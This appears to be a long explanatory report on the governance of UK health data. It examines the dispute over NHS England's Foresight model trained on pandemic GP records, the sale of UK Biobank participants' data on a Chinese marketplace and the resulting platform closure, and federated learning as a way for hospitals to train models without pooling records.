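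In 2023 a team from University College London and King's College London began work on a national version inside NHS England's secure data environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the training data as more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. The data included hospital admissions, diagnoses, medicines and vaccinations, but no clinical notes, blood tests or scans. *Foresight-SDE*, the researchers' poster, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The poster may describe a different stage of the work, or the data left after exclusions.

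Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power. Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, reported that the team started from Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released openly. Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025) explain in their slides, *Foresight*, that the model, like Curiosity, simulates possible futures from a patient's coded history to estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary.

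When the researchers announced the project on 7 May 2025, they said the model might predict hospital stays, heart attacks or new diagnoses early enough for doctors to prevent some of them. Two cabinet ministers gave supportive quotes. The next day, Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported that the model was limited to COVID-19 research for now.

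That limit mattered because some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors. In May, a joint information technology committee of their two main national organisations, the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the committee said nobody had told it that GP data collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train an AI model. On 4 June, RCGP (2025) published its call for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner.

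NHS England had paused the project by the next day. The minutes of the Advisory Group for Data (2025) for 5 June record that NHS England did so at the joint committee's request, and that NHS England's data protection office was reviewing how the data had been shared.

### Was Foresight COVID-19 research?

In England, the health secretary can direct NHS England to collect data, and NHS England can then require GP practices to supply it. The health service used this process under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions of 2020 to build a national collection called GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research. According to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, the collection holds the coded GP history of every patient in England except those who told their practice not to share it. Patients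 who had registered only the separate national opt-out were included, because that opt-out had an exception for the pandemic. In return, the health service promised to use the data only for COVID-19 purposes.

The Foresight team got access through a consortium led by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). The consortium's agreement with NHS England covers research into how COVID-19 and other illnesses affect each other.

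Suppose Ruth Adler were English. The agreement would clearly cover a study of whether kidney patients like her were more likely to die of COVID-19, or whether lockdowns delayed their treatment. It is much less clear whether it covers a model that learns to predict kidney failure in anyone, along with thousands of other events.

The researchers had a reasonable case that it fitted. The data start more than a year before the pandemic, and the model receives calendar dates, so it can learn how care changed in 2020. A model may also need to learn much ordinary medicine before it can predict what the pandemic did to people with heart disease. According to a passage quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the predictions the team had generated before the pause were for "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". The team published a preprint about the project in August 2026.

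This last argument would justify almost any medical model, since the pandemic affected the care of nearly every illness. The researchers' poster lists forecasting demand, predicting risk and simulating clinical trials as applications. NHS England's case study describes uses beyond COVID-19 research as a later aim. The team may therefore have respected the limit so far, but the later aim also suggests that COVID-19 research was more a condition of access than the reason for building the model. In effect, the parties disagree about whether the purpose of training depends on the predictions the researchers test or on everything the model learns to predict.

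A ruling on eight other projects gives some idea of how an independent reviewer might have decided. On 12 June 2025 the Advisory Group for Data (2025) considered the last projects waiting to start under the consortium's agreement, all of which wanted the pandemic GP data. It supported four and declined to support the other four. (medConfidential's complaint says that the group turned down the majority.)

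The group asked whether COVID-19 was central enough to each project. It supported a study of how patients with an irregular heartbeat used healthcare before and after the pandemic. It didn't support one on prescriptions for stroke survivors before and during the pandemic, or one that simulated how doctors detect disease of the aorta, the body's main artery. Most members thought COVID-19 had been added to wider work in the aorta project. The difference between the supported and rejected projects is not obvious, and two members disagreed with the majority on three of the four rejections.

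The closest comparison with Foresight is a study of stroke and dementia that aimed, in part, to better predict patients' risk. The group accepted this aim but told the researchers to focus on COVID-19. Foresight was much broader, so by the same standard the group might well have rejected it, or approved it only with tight limits on what the team could predict.

Researchers could also ask to broaden the purpose of a pandemic project. At the same meeting, the group supported NHS England's decision to let another pandemic study, run by the universities of Oxford and Liverpool, expand from COVID-19 to all outbreaks and threats to public health, though that study may have relied on different data and legal powers.

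### Who could have stopped it?

| Body | Power | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GP practices | Control their own records, but had to supply the pandemic data | Objected through their joint committee after the announcement |
| Profession Advisory Group | Advises NHS England on the use of GP data | Reviewed the consortium's agreement in 2020 and 2021, before Foresight existed |
| Consortium's approvals board | Decided which projects could run under the agreement | Seems to have approved Foresight |
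| Research ethics committee | Can refuse approval, though the law doesn't require it for de-identified records | Approved the consortium's programme as a whole |
| Advisory Group for Data | Advises NHS England | Discussed Foresight only after the announcement |
| NHS England | Binding: grants, limits and withdraws access | Signed the agreement, hosted the training, then paused it |
| National Data Guardian | Issues guidance that NHS bodies must take into account | Had no recorded part in the pause |
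| Information Commissioner | Binding: can order an organisation to stop and can fine it | Investigated a complaint from the BMA |

Each GP practice is the data controller for its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), but it has little control over a copy that it has had to hand over. The practices' main protection was supposed to be the Profession Advisory Group, on which the BMA and RCGP both sit. According to medConfidential, NHS England says in its description of its own process that this group will review any application that includes GP data. The group saw the consortium's agreement twice, the second time in July 2021. No minutes show that it saw Foresight, which explains how the BMA and RCGP could be surprised by the project.

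The gap arose because NHS England's reviewers looked at the agreement and the consortium looked at the individual projects. Under the consortium's working rules, as quoted by medConfidential, an Approvals and Oversight Board approves each proposal, approves it with conditions or rejects it. Members of the public helped review Foresight, and decisions took about a month on average. This arrangement was sensible in 2020, when researchers needed answers about a new disease within weeks, but harder to defend three years later for a new kind of project. By medConfidential's count, more than 100 projects went through the consortium without separate review by the Advisory Group for Data.

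The consortium's papers cite a similar umbrella approval, which a research ethics committee in north-east England granted in 2020. This is a common way to approve a database, but it means the approval was about three years old when work on Foresight began.

medConfidential accuses HDR UK of deceiving NHS England's reviewers. The public documents support a less dramatic explanation. NHS England knew that the consortium was starting projects of its own, because it had told the team before the June meeting that no more could begin under the agreement. medConfidential presents that instruction as a response to the questions about Foresight, but the minutes don't link the two. Its stronger evidence concerns transparency. NHS England's public register of data uses listed the agreement but not the AI project, so a patient or GP who checked the register would not have learned that Foresight existed.

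### Advice that NHS England can ignore

Even if the Foresight team had applied to the Advisory Group for Data, the group could not have refused permission, because it only advises NHS England's senior information risk owner, who makes the decision. Its members include specialists in ethics and data protection, lay people, clinicians and NHS England staff. Independent members are meant to be in the majority, but only three of the six members at the 12 June meeting were independent. One of the independent members declared some involvement with Foresight's subject matter through a job at South London and Maudsley, and the group allowed that member to take part in the discussion.

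NHS England also chooses much of what the group sees. For the eight COVID-19 projects, the group worked from a "curated set of documentation" that didn't make clear which datasets each project would use. A month after the Foresight announcement, members had to ask whether any of the eight involved AI. They advised that applications should be open about any models the researchers planned to create, and that somebody should know what happens to those models when a project ends. They noted that the training data would no longer be readily available by then, making the work hard to repeat.

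The group learns of decisions on some requests only after they have been made. On 12 June it heard that NHS England had already allowed Carnall Farrar, a commercial consultancy, to keep data for six years instead of five. The group didn't oppose the extension, but it complained that NHS England still hadn't dealt with several points from the agreement's last full independent review, in January 2023.

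The advice still has value. A year later, the Advisory Group for Data (2026) advised against three of the five new or amended outside requests at its June meeting, including one from Johnson & Johnson's medical devices business. Published minutes make such advice awkward to ignore and are the main reason outsiders can reconstruct what happened to Foresight. Cosmos publishes nothing comparable about Curiosity. However, the Advisory Group can only advise on projects that NHS England brings to it.

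The National Data Guardian, an official who promotes patients' interests in how the health service uses their data, has a similar weakness. The Guardian can ask awkward questions in public. In 2026, for example, NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request* explained why three engineers from the American company Palantir had administrator access to one of its data platforms. medConfidential asked the Guardian to consider whether Foresight had broken the NHS principle that patients should not be surprised by how their data are used, but a finding of a breach would not have bound NHS England.

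### What did the Information Commissioner decide?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the only outside body in the dispute that could have ordered NHS England to stop. It investigated after the BMA complained. The only detailed public account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, which had briefed the ICO against the project and is openly hostile to HDR UK.

By that account, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO agreed that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, which ended the complaint against HDR UK. medConfidential also says the ICO found that the team hadn't followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project because NHS England had relied on HDR UK's assurance that it was. If this is accurate, nobody outside the project tested whether Foresight was a COVID-19 project, though its access to the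 GP data depended on that claim.

The ICO's reasoning is hard to check. When someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of the material, according to an entry in its log of information requests, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). medConfidential writes in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the investigation report seems not to be public.

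The finding is also hard to reconcile with other documents. The Advisory Group for Data's minutes list 16 universities, but not NHS England or HDR UK, as the data controllers for the consortium's agreement. medConfidential argues that HDR UK must also have been a controller, because the 2026 preprint lists HDR UK's data science centre as the first contact for anyone who wants access to the data. This is weak evidence, since an organisation can handle enquiries for another. The approvals board is better evidence, because deciding which projects may use the data is close to deciding what the data are for. So the universities were the listed controllers, HDR UK's consortium chose the projects, and NHS England apparently carried the legal responsibility.

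### The data never left

NHS England's main defence is that the records and the trained model stayed inside its secure data environment. Only approved researchers could use them, Amazon and Databricks could see neither, and nothing could leave without a check. medConfidential accepts that they stayed there, and its complaint describes the model as sitting in a locked folder under NHS England's control.

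This is a substantial defence. UK Biobank's data ended up online because researchers held copies, and nobody has reported a leak of the Foresight data. The arrangement also meant that NHS England could enforce the pause by closing the researchers' access, whereas a hospital that has sent out copies of its records can only ask the recipients to stop.

The GPs were complaining about how the records were used, not about a leak. RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that data weren't "being used beyond its scope". Patients had accepted, or at least not refused, the use of their GP records in an emergency, and keeping those records secure doesn't entitle NHS England to choose a new purpose for them.

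Removing names does not settle the dispute either. One minister quoted in the announcement called the data "anonymised", but they were pseudonymised, and such data count as personal data under the ICO's guidance. medConfidential points out that the birth dates of a woman's three children would almost certainly single out her record. Even truly anonymous data would not have settled the dispute, because the COVID-19 limit came from the health secretary's directions as well as from data protection law.

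The defence would become weaker if NHS England let the model leave the environment. medConfidential says the team had not worked out how to show that the model contained no patient data, and describes it as several gigabytes. That probably makes it much larger than the 50-million-parameter hospital model in which researchers found very little memorisation. If Foresight stays inside the environment, the risk of it exposing patient data is small, but doctors can make little use of it.

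Secrecy inside the environment also meant that outsiders could not judge whether the project had succeeded. According to the preprint, the team had trained several versions of the model and measured their performance, but had not yet asked to export any results when the project was paused. medConfidential concludes that the announcement either had no basis or relied on results that had not gone through the output check. That goes too far for most of the announcement, which described what the model "could" do. The criticism is fairer of NHS England's case study, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", although no outsider had seen results that demonstrated any.

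### New directions in 2026

In 2026 a new direction allowed NHS England to reuse the pandemic GP data for other purposes, according to medConfidential, which regards this as a broken promise. Cathie Sudlow, HDR UK's former chief scientist, had told a parliamentary committee that emergency rules had improved access to linked data, and that similar access could do as much or more good for heart disease, cancer and dementia. Both positions have merit. Researchers could learn a lot from the GP records, but patients who accept an emergency measure need to know that it will end with the emergency, or they may refuse the next one.

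The change doesn't cover everything collected during the pandemic. In June 2026 NHS England briefed the Advisory Group for Data on each dataset. Some collections had a current direction, some needed another one, and some had stopped. The COVID-19 Ethnic Category Dataset, which records the best available information on each patient's ethnicity, can still be used only for COVID-19 purposes. The group was disappointed and advised NHS England to look for a lawful way to collect ethnicity data of the same quality.

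This could affect Foresight if the team trained the model on that dataset. medConfidential suspects they might have, because the researchers stress how well their data represent the population, yet the preprint doesn't list the dataset among its sources. The simpler explanation for the omission is that they didn't use it, but a register entry that named the datasets for each project would have shown whether they did.

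A new direction also doesn't show that the original training was lawful, since NHS England gave access under the old one. According to medConfidential, nobody had submitted Foresight to the normal approval process by November 2026. If the researchers apply, the Advisory Group for Data can give its opinion on the model for the first time, and NHS England will again make the decision. Ministers may also soon have more say over GP records, under plans that Ali describes as moving control from clinicians to politicians.

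## What happens after researchers have been given access?

UK Biobank avoids Foresight's main problem because its 500,000 volunteers consented to let academic and commercial researchers anywhere in the world use their data. The volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, at ages 40 to 69, gave blood samples and answered questions about their lives. UK Biobank also vets everyone who applies to use the data. Even so, in April 2026 it found participants' data for sale on a Chinese marketplace and traced it to projects it had approved.

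### From downloads to a platform

A research institution that wants access needs a track record in health research and can't be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. UK Biobank checks the backgrounds of the individual researchers too. The institution then signs a contract, usually for three years, which forbids it from passing the data to anyone else and requires it to delete the data when the project ends.

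When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, they downloaded specific data to answer a question they had stated in advance. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report*, a change in 2016 and 2017 let them request broader datasets for exploratory work. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded participants' data.

UK Biobank began building an online analysis platform in 2020, mainly because the whole genomes of 500,000 people would be too large for most researchers to download.

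| Period | How researchers worked | What kept copies from spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Downloaded the data | The contract |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | Analysed whole genomes on the platform, but could still download most other data | The contract, and a block on downloading genomes |
| Mid-2024 to April 2026 | Used the platform by default | The contract, training, and a block on downloading any data that UK Biobank supplied |

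After the 2024 change, about 3,000 projects kept the copies they already had, and about 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026. Researchers also need to take their results off the platform to publish them. Most secure data environments check these files before they leave, but nobody did so on this platform.

UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that researchers wouldn't get GP records through the platform until it had one. NHS England could insist on this because it controlled records that UK Biobank wanted, but the data already on the platform stayed available without a check. In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) criticised UK Biobank for running the platform "seemingly without output checking" and without an independent assessment.

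### Supervision by annual report

After approval, UK Biobank relied heavily on self-reporting by researchers. Each institution filed an annual report confirming that it was complying with the contract and that everyone with access was registered. The Oversight Committee calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, although they are made only once a year.

UK Biobank also compared publications with the approved project and checked whether the registered researchers were among the authors. This could reveal that a team had studied something else, but only after it had published. The company that provides the platform looked for unusual downloads after they had happened.

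UK Biobank describes its approach using the Five Safes, a widely used British framework for judging whether data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. It cites its review of publications as the safeguard for outputs. In the North East and North Cumbria environment, by contrast, a reviewer has to approve a file before it leaves.

### Data that researchers published by accident

Scientific journals encourage researchers to publish their code so that others can check the analysis. During 2025, a growing number of UK Biobank's users accidentally published participants' data with their code, which is how the Guardian got the records for its re-identification test. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security at UK Biobank*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute counts hundreds of public leaks in a year.

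UK Biobank says on its data security page that its response includes mandatory training, daily automated scans for data in the wrong place, and sanctions. It suspended a major US university's access because one researcher there had been careless.

The committee's longer-term remedy is to get rid of the copies, since researchers who have no copy can't publish one by mistake. This makes sense but will take a lot of work. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended haven't confirmed that they deleted the data. The contract allows UK Biobank to audit deletions, and the committee wants it to start, choosing which institutions to audit based on risk. As Rocher points out, audits can't help with data that are already online, where anyone may have copied them.

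About 200 institutions also have exemptions that let them keep downloaded data, typically until the end of 2026. UK Biobank created the exemptions after researchers who work with scans objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that image-analysis models can take months to develop and run, and that this work would stop without an exemption. She acknowledges her conflict of interest, but her objection is serious for medical AI. Some of the developers with the best case for keeping copies are training image-reading models, and no output check on the platform would cover what they do with them.

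### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Nearly all offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download free. Three appeared to offer participants' data, and one of these advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes.

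UK Biobank could trace the data by matching the codes that replace participants' names to the project that received them. It concluded that people had exported data from the platform in breach of contract. In two of the three cases, the lead researcher said that the person responsible had not been registered on the project. UK Biobank had vetted the project and its registered researchers, but not that person.

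Alibaba removed the listings, with support from the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, though there is little evidence for this. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of participants' data connected with one listing, so at least one seller could probably have supplied a buyer.

The committee acknowledged that it could verify little. It relied heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers said, and doesn't know what motivated the sellers or who stood to gain. The second case is still confusing because a screenshot in the listing contained codes from one project, but the dataset had gone to a different project at another hospital. UK Biobank banned two hospitals involved in the first project and may reconsider when it finishes investigating. In June it was still checking access logs from as far back as mid-2024, and those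 logs may be incomplete.

UK Biobank already had tools for detecting exposed data, but an outside risk expert who advised the committee noted that the tools had not found any of the listings.

### How independent was the investigation?

UK Biobank's board set up the Oversight Committee and chose its five members:

- Bernard Taylor (chair), a trustee who also chairs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee and its information governance committee
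- Michael Ferguson, a trustee who chairs the committee that oversees access to the data
- Nicola Perrin, a trustee who chairs its ethics advisory committee
- Anthony Finkelstein and Adrian Smith, external members of the information governance committee

The secretary was Jonathan Sellors, UK Biobank's general counsel and data protection officer. He was also one of the executives Taylor and Ferguson interviewed for the investigation.

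BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* describes the committee as independent. That description fits the risk expert, whom the committee doesn't name, and to some extent the two external members. The other three help to run the organisation they were examining, and Ferguson's committee oversees the access process under review. UK Biobank openly describes three of the members as its own trustees in its summary for participants.

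The committee still criticised the executives for being too slow to tell the board, which heard in full only a week after the tip-off, and too slow to tell participants. UK Biobank published the whole 55-page report. But both criticisms concern what happened after the tip-off, rather than the earlier decision to let researchers take results off the platform without a check. Taylor came closer to addressing that decision in the covering letter, apologising for being too slow to police what researchers did with the data.

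The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. Besides the audits and an output check, UK Biobank will review all its access procedures, consider tougher sanctions, and set up its own security team. Executives will have to report serious incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours. The Oversight Committee itself will supervise the work. Andrew Morris, the director of HDR UK, welcomed the report but told the Science Media Centre that restoring confidence would also depend on "independent scrutiny".

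### What does an output check involve?

Suppose a researcher wants to take out a table of kidney injuries by age group. A checker first makes sure each row describes a group and not a person, then looks for very small counts. The checker must also check whether a reader could work out a number the researcher has hidden. If the table shows 24 and 31 cases in two age groups, hides the third and gives a total of 58, the hidden number is 3. UK Biobank's guidance on publishing tells researchers to leave hidden counts out of their totals for this reason.

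A person can check a table like this in a few minutes. Results from genetic studies are harder to check, because a study may produce a result for each of millions of genetic variants. Nobody can read a file of that size line by line, and at a glance a row about a variant may look much like a row about a participant.

Trained models are even harder to check because they have no rows to inspect. A checker would have to test whether, for example, a model that warns of kidney problems reveals anything about the people in its training data. Canaries, which are fake records planted to detect leaks, would help only if the developer had added them before training. The checker could try membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but this takes expertise and computing time. The committee wants UK Biobank to speed up its review of this risk but sets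 no rule for when a model may leave the platform. The North East and North Cumbria environment normally keeps models inside, which avoids the problem.

UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, because nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month. That is one checker for about every 60 users, or roughly two and a half hours per user per month. This would be far more time than needed to check a single table, but it might be too little for several large genetic files. UK Biobank doesn't say how many files it assumed, so the estimate is hard to assess.

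It plans instead to have software, including AI, sort the files and send the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose researchers submit 20,000 files a month, of which 20 contain participants' data. If the software catches 95% of the bad files and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, staff will have to inspect about 420 files. They will find 19 of the 20 bad files, but the software will release the other one, which could contain records on every participant.

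These numbers are invented, and UK Biobank's software may do much better. It may also be worse at stopping deliberate attempts to take data out than at stopping mistakes. The committee is therefore too confident in saying that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once there is an output check. A check would make such an incident much less likely, but it would do nothing about the copies researchers already hold.

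### One ethics approval for thousands of projects

The Health Research Authority (HRA) appoints the NHS research ethics committees. One, North West – Haydock, approved UK Biobank as a whole in April 2021, so researchers with an approved project don't need separate ethics approval. According to the HRA's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026), UK Biobank decides who gets access, and the ethics committee requires it to follow its vetting process.

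Individual projects get some ethical review. Ethox, an ethics centre at the University of Oxford, reviews the applications, and UK Biobank's access committee refers some of them to its ethics advisory committee or a panel of participants. All these bodies advise UK Biobank, which makes the decision.

Approving the whole database avoids thousands of separate reviews, many of which would probably lead to few objections. But the ethics committee formally reviews the database only every few years. It last approved the database five months before the platform opened to all researchers, and three years before UK Biobank made the platform the default. The next review was due in April 2026, the same month as the listings, but UK Biobank asked for more time and the HRA granted a six-month extension.

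UK Biobank reported the listings to the ethics committee on 28 April, two weeks after the tip-off and five days after a minister had announced them in Parliament. The HRA was already looking into whether there had been a serious breach of the conditions of approval. It was still investigating in June.

More frequent reviews might have led someone to question the missing output check. But they would have been unlikely to reveal that an unregistered person was using the platform, because that requires someone to monitor users' daily activity.

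### Sanctions and a closed platform

UK Biobank's main sanction is to take away access. It banned the hospitals it connected to the three listings and is requiring some of them to close their other projects and delete their data. A hospital that needs the data for future research has good reason to fear losing access, but someone who was never registered has much less to lose. A ban also doesn't recover data that has already been copied.

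Thomas asked what legal action anyone was taking. UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 17 April and had answered its questions by 5 May. The ICO's criminal investigators also opened an enquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence under data protection law. The June report mentions no decision in either matter. Even if the investigators identify an offence, British authorities may find it hard to prosecute a person in China.

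Ministers have mostly responded with guidance. In the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament*, the minister promised new guidance on the control of data from research studies. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) followed in July and sets out how organisations should make genetic data available to approved users.

The strongest measure was closing the platform, which UK Biobank did on 23 April at the government's request. This stopped further exports, but it also cut off everyone who had followed the rules. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers and ended running analyses. Some users warned that they would miss thesis deadlines or funding milestones. Two days before the closure, Collins had told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that researchers had published nearly 20,000 papers using the data, about 5,000 of them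 in 2025 (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). A long closure therefore delays a lot of medical research, though the number of discoveries delayed is hard to estimate.

By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw in some way.

UK Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased return from September, open only to researchers and institutions up to date with their training, annual reports and data deletion. This gives the institutions that never confirmed deletion a strong reason to do so. Users won't be able to export results at first. UK Biobank plans to start a limited manual check later in 2026 and an automated one by early 2027, although the June report schedules the AI part for April to June 2027. It has also stopped accepting applications for new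 projects and hopes to resume in late 2026.

The platform did not reopen in September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says that outside experts must first confirm that the platform is secure, and that the public bodies that supply health records must also be satisfied. These bodies can therefore keep the platform closed, which is a much stronger power than the Advisory Group for Data had over Foresight.

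On 22 October, Collins wrote that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the controllers of the health data, according to Caixin's mid-November Chinese news report, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about a "staged reopening", but doesn't say whether any of them can log in yet.

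## Does keeping records inside each hospital remove the need for a supervisor?

UK Biobank lost control of participants' data because researchers could take copies. Federated learning avoids this by leaving the records in each hospital and moving the model between hospitals. There is no central database to leak or sell, and each hospital gets a real chance to refuse. But somebody still has to judge whether the model is a good idea and whether the records are accurate. Patient data may also leave the hospital once doctors use the finished tool.

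### How hospitals train a model together

Suppose three hospitals want to build a kidney alarm, and none of them will release its records. They appoint a coordinator, such as a university or a company, and train the model in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends each hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, which changes the model's parameters.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters and the number of patients it used.
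4. The coordinator averages the parameters, weighting each hospital by its number of patients.
5. The coordinator sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

If the hospitals have *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ patients and send back the values *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ for a parameter, its new value is

(*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + *n*₃*w*₃) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

The coordinator does this for every parameter in the model. Take one that sets how strongly a rise in creatinine increases the predicted risk:

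| Hospital | Patients | Value after local training | Patients × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.80 | 4,800 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.50 | 1,500 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.20 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 6,500 |

The new value is 6,500 / 10,000 = 0.65. A simple average would have been 0.50, but Hospital A counts six times as much as Hospital C. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) trained models across three institutions and found that the benefit of further rounds tapered off after five to ten.

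Federated models are usually slightly less accurate than models trained on pooled records. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 160 articles on this. Pooled models did better in 78% of comparisons on measures that depend on an alert threshold, such as accuracy, but in only 51% on ranking measures such as AUROC. Where both were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Garcia-Dias and colleagues argue that the comparison with pooling often doesn't matter, because the hospitals couldn't lawfully pool their records anyway. The review also found that federated models did better than models trained at a single hospital in 83% of comparisons on accuracy.

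### EXAM and its successors

The best-known early example is EXAM, a model that predicted how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 symptoms would need 24 and 72 hours after arriving in the emergency department. Twenty institutes on four continents trained it on 16,148 cases, using a chest X-ray and 19 items from each patient's record (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021, *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*). The chip maker NVIDIA organised the study.

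For the 24-hour prediction, models that the institutes trained alone had an average AUROC of 0.795 on their own patients and 0.667 on patients from all the sites. EXAM scored 0.920. The researchers then tested EXAM at three hospitals that had not helped train it. At the largest, it correctly identified 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours, and 88% of those who would not. This was a fairly easy test, though, because all three hospitals were in Massachusetts and several training sites were in the Boston area.

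Small hospitals seem to gain the most from federated learning. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals and found that the substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A partner with plenty of data may gain nothing. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained a federated model on Danish and Norwegian registries. Its AUROC on Norwegian patients was 0.791, against 0.802 for a model trained on Norwegian data alone, a difference within the margin of error. This makes federations harder to organise, because hospitals with a lot of data have little reason to join.

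Two of the best-documented deployments of 2026 ran on real hospital networks but didn't use the hospitals' own patient records. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the university hospitals of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, with a coordinator in Darmstadt, trained a model to outline tissue on microscope slides of tumours from public collections. On a score where 1 means perfect overlap with experts' outlines, the model averaged 0.764 for breast cancer and 0.754 for bowel cancer. A pooled model for bowel cancer scored 0.719, but with 12 training cases in total, that isn't good evidence that federation beats pooling. Garcia-Dias and colleagues linked a site in Britain with one in Thailand and used synthetic chest X-rays, so they didn't need formal ethics review. Both studies show that the technology works through hospital firewalls,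 but neither tested whether hospitals could agree on the use of real patients' records.

The Cancer AI Alliance is trying this with real records. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024), the Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle coordinates the work, and each of the four member centres keeps its own data. The records cover more than a million patients, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025). One of the alliance's eight pilot projects aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiation. Fred Hutch (March 2026) reported that this model was still months away. Its developer, Clemens Grassberger, said he remained cautious because he had seen many approaches fail in the last 15 years.

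### What federation leaves undecided

The dispute over Foresight was about purpose, and keeping the records in GP practices wouldn't have resolved it. Whether a model that predicts every kind of illness counts as a COVID-19 project doesn't depend on whether its training data sits on one computer or thousands. Federation could have changed who was able to object, though. The practices had to hand over their pandemic data, but in a voluntary federation each could have refused to run the training.

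FLIP, the software that Garcia-Dias and colleagues built, enforces this refusal. A data access committee at each site considers each project, and the software won't send a training job to a site that hasn't approved the project. It also shows the site whether the job will train a model or only test one. In the version used for the British and Thai study, people with authority over the whole network could apparently record a site's approval. Since a release in September 2026, approval has required someone with authority at the site. Cancer AI Alliance projects follow protocols approved by an institutional review board, which adds an ethics review that federation doesn't provide.

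Data quality is harder to check in a federation because nobody at the centre can open a record. In the kidney example, suppose Hospital A's value of 0.80 was too high because its staff code kidney injuries too freely. The coordinator would still give that value 60% of the weight, because the weights depend on each hospital's number of patients, not the quality of its records. Technical mistakes can also go unnoticed. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that faulty code once fed their model sideways X-rays, and every score fell without an error message appearing.

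Hospitals can reduce this risk by running the same quality software and checking a sample of charts, as the CHoRUS hospitals do. They can also test the model locally and send back only the scores. An outside supervisor could test models this way too, as long as someone had checked the local labels.

Ownership of the finished model depends on the contract. The coordinator holds the model, although it was trained on the hospitals' patient records and they supplied much of the computing. The institutes that trained EXAM received access to it, but access doesn't settle who may sell a model or charge for its use. Hospitals would do well to agree on these rights before the first round of training, while they can still refuse to take part.

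A hospital can easily leave a federation, but its earlier contributions are hard to remove. If Hospital C withdrew after the first round, the coordinator could recalculate that round's average without it to get 6,300 / 9,000 = 0.70. But if Hospitals A and B had already started the next round from 0.65, they would have to repeat all the training done since then. Hospital C also can't stop the other two from continuing. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a 2026 review, recommends that the partners define who may start training, who approves updates and who responds to security or performance problems.

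### What can an update reveal?

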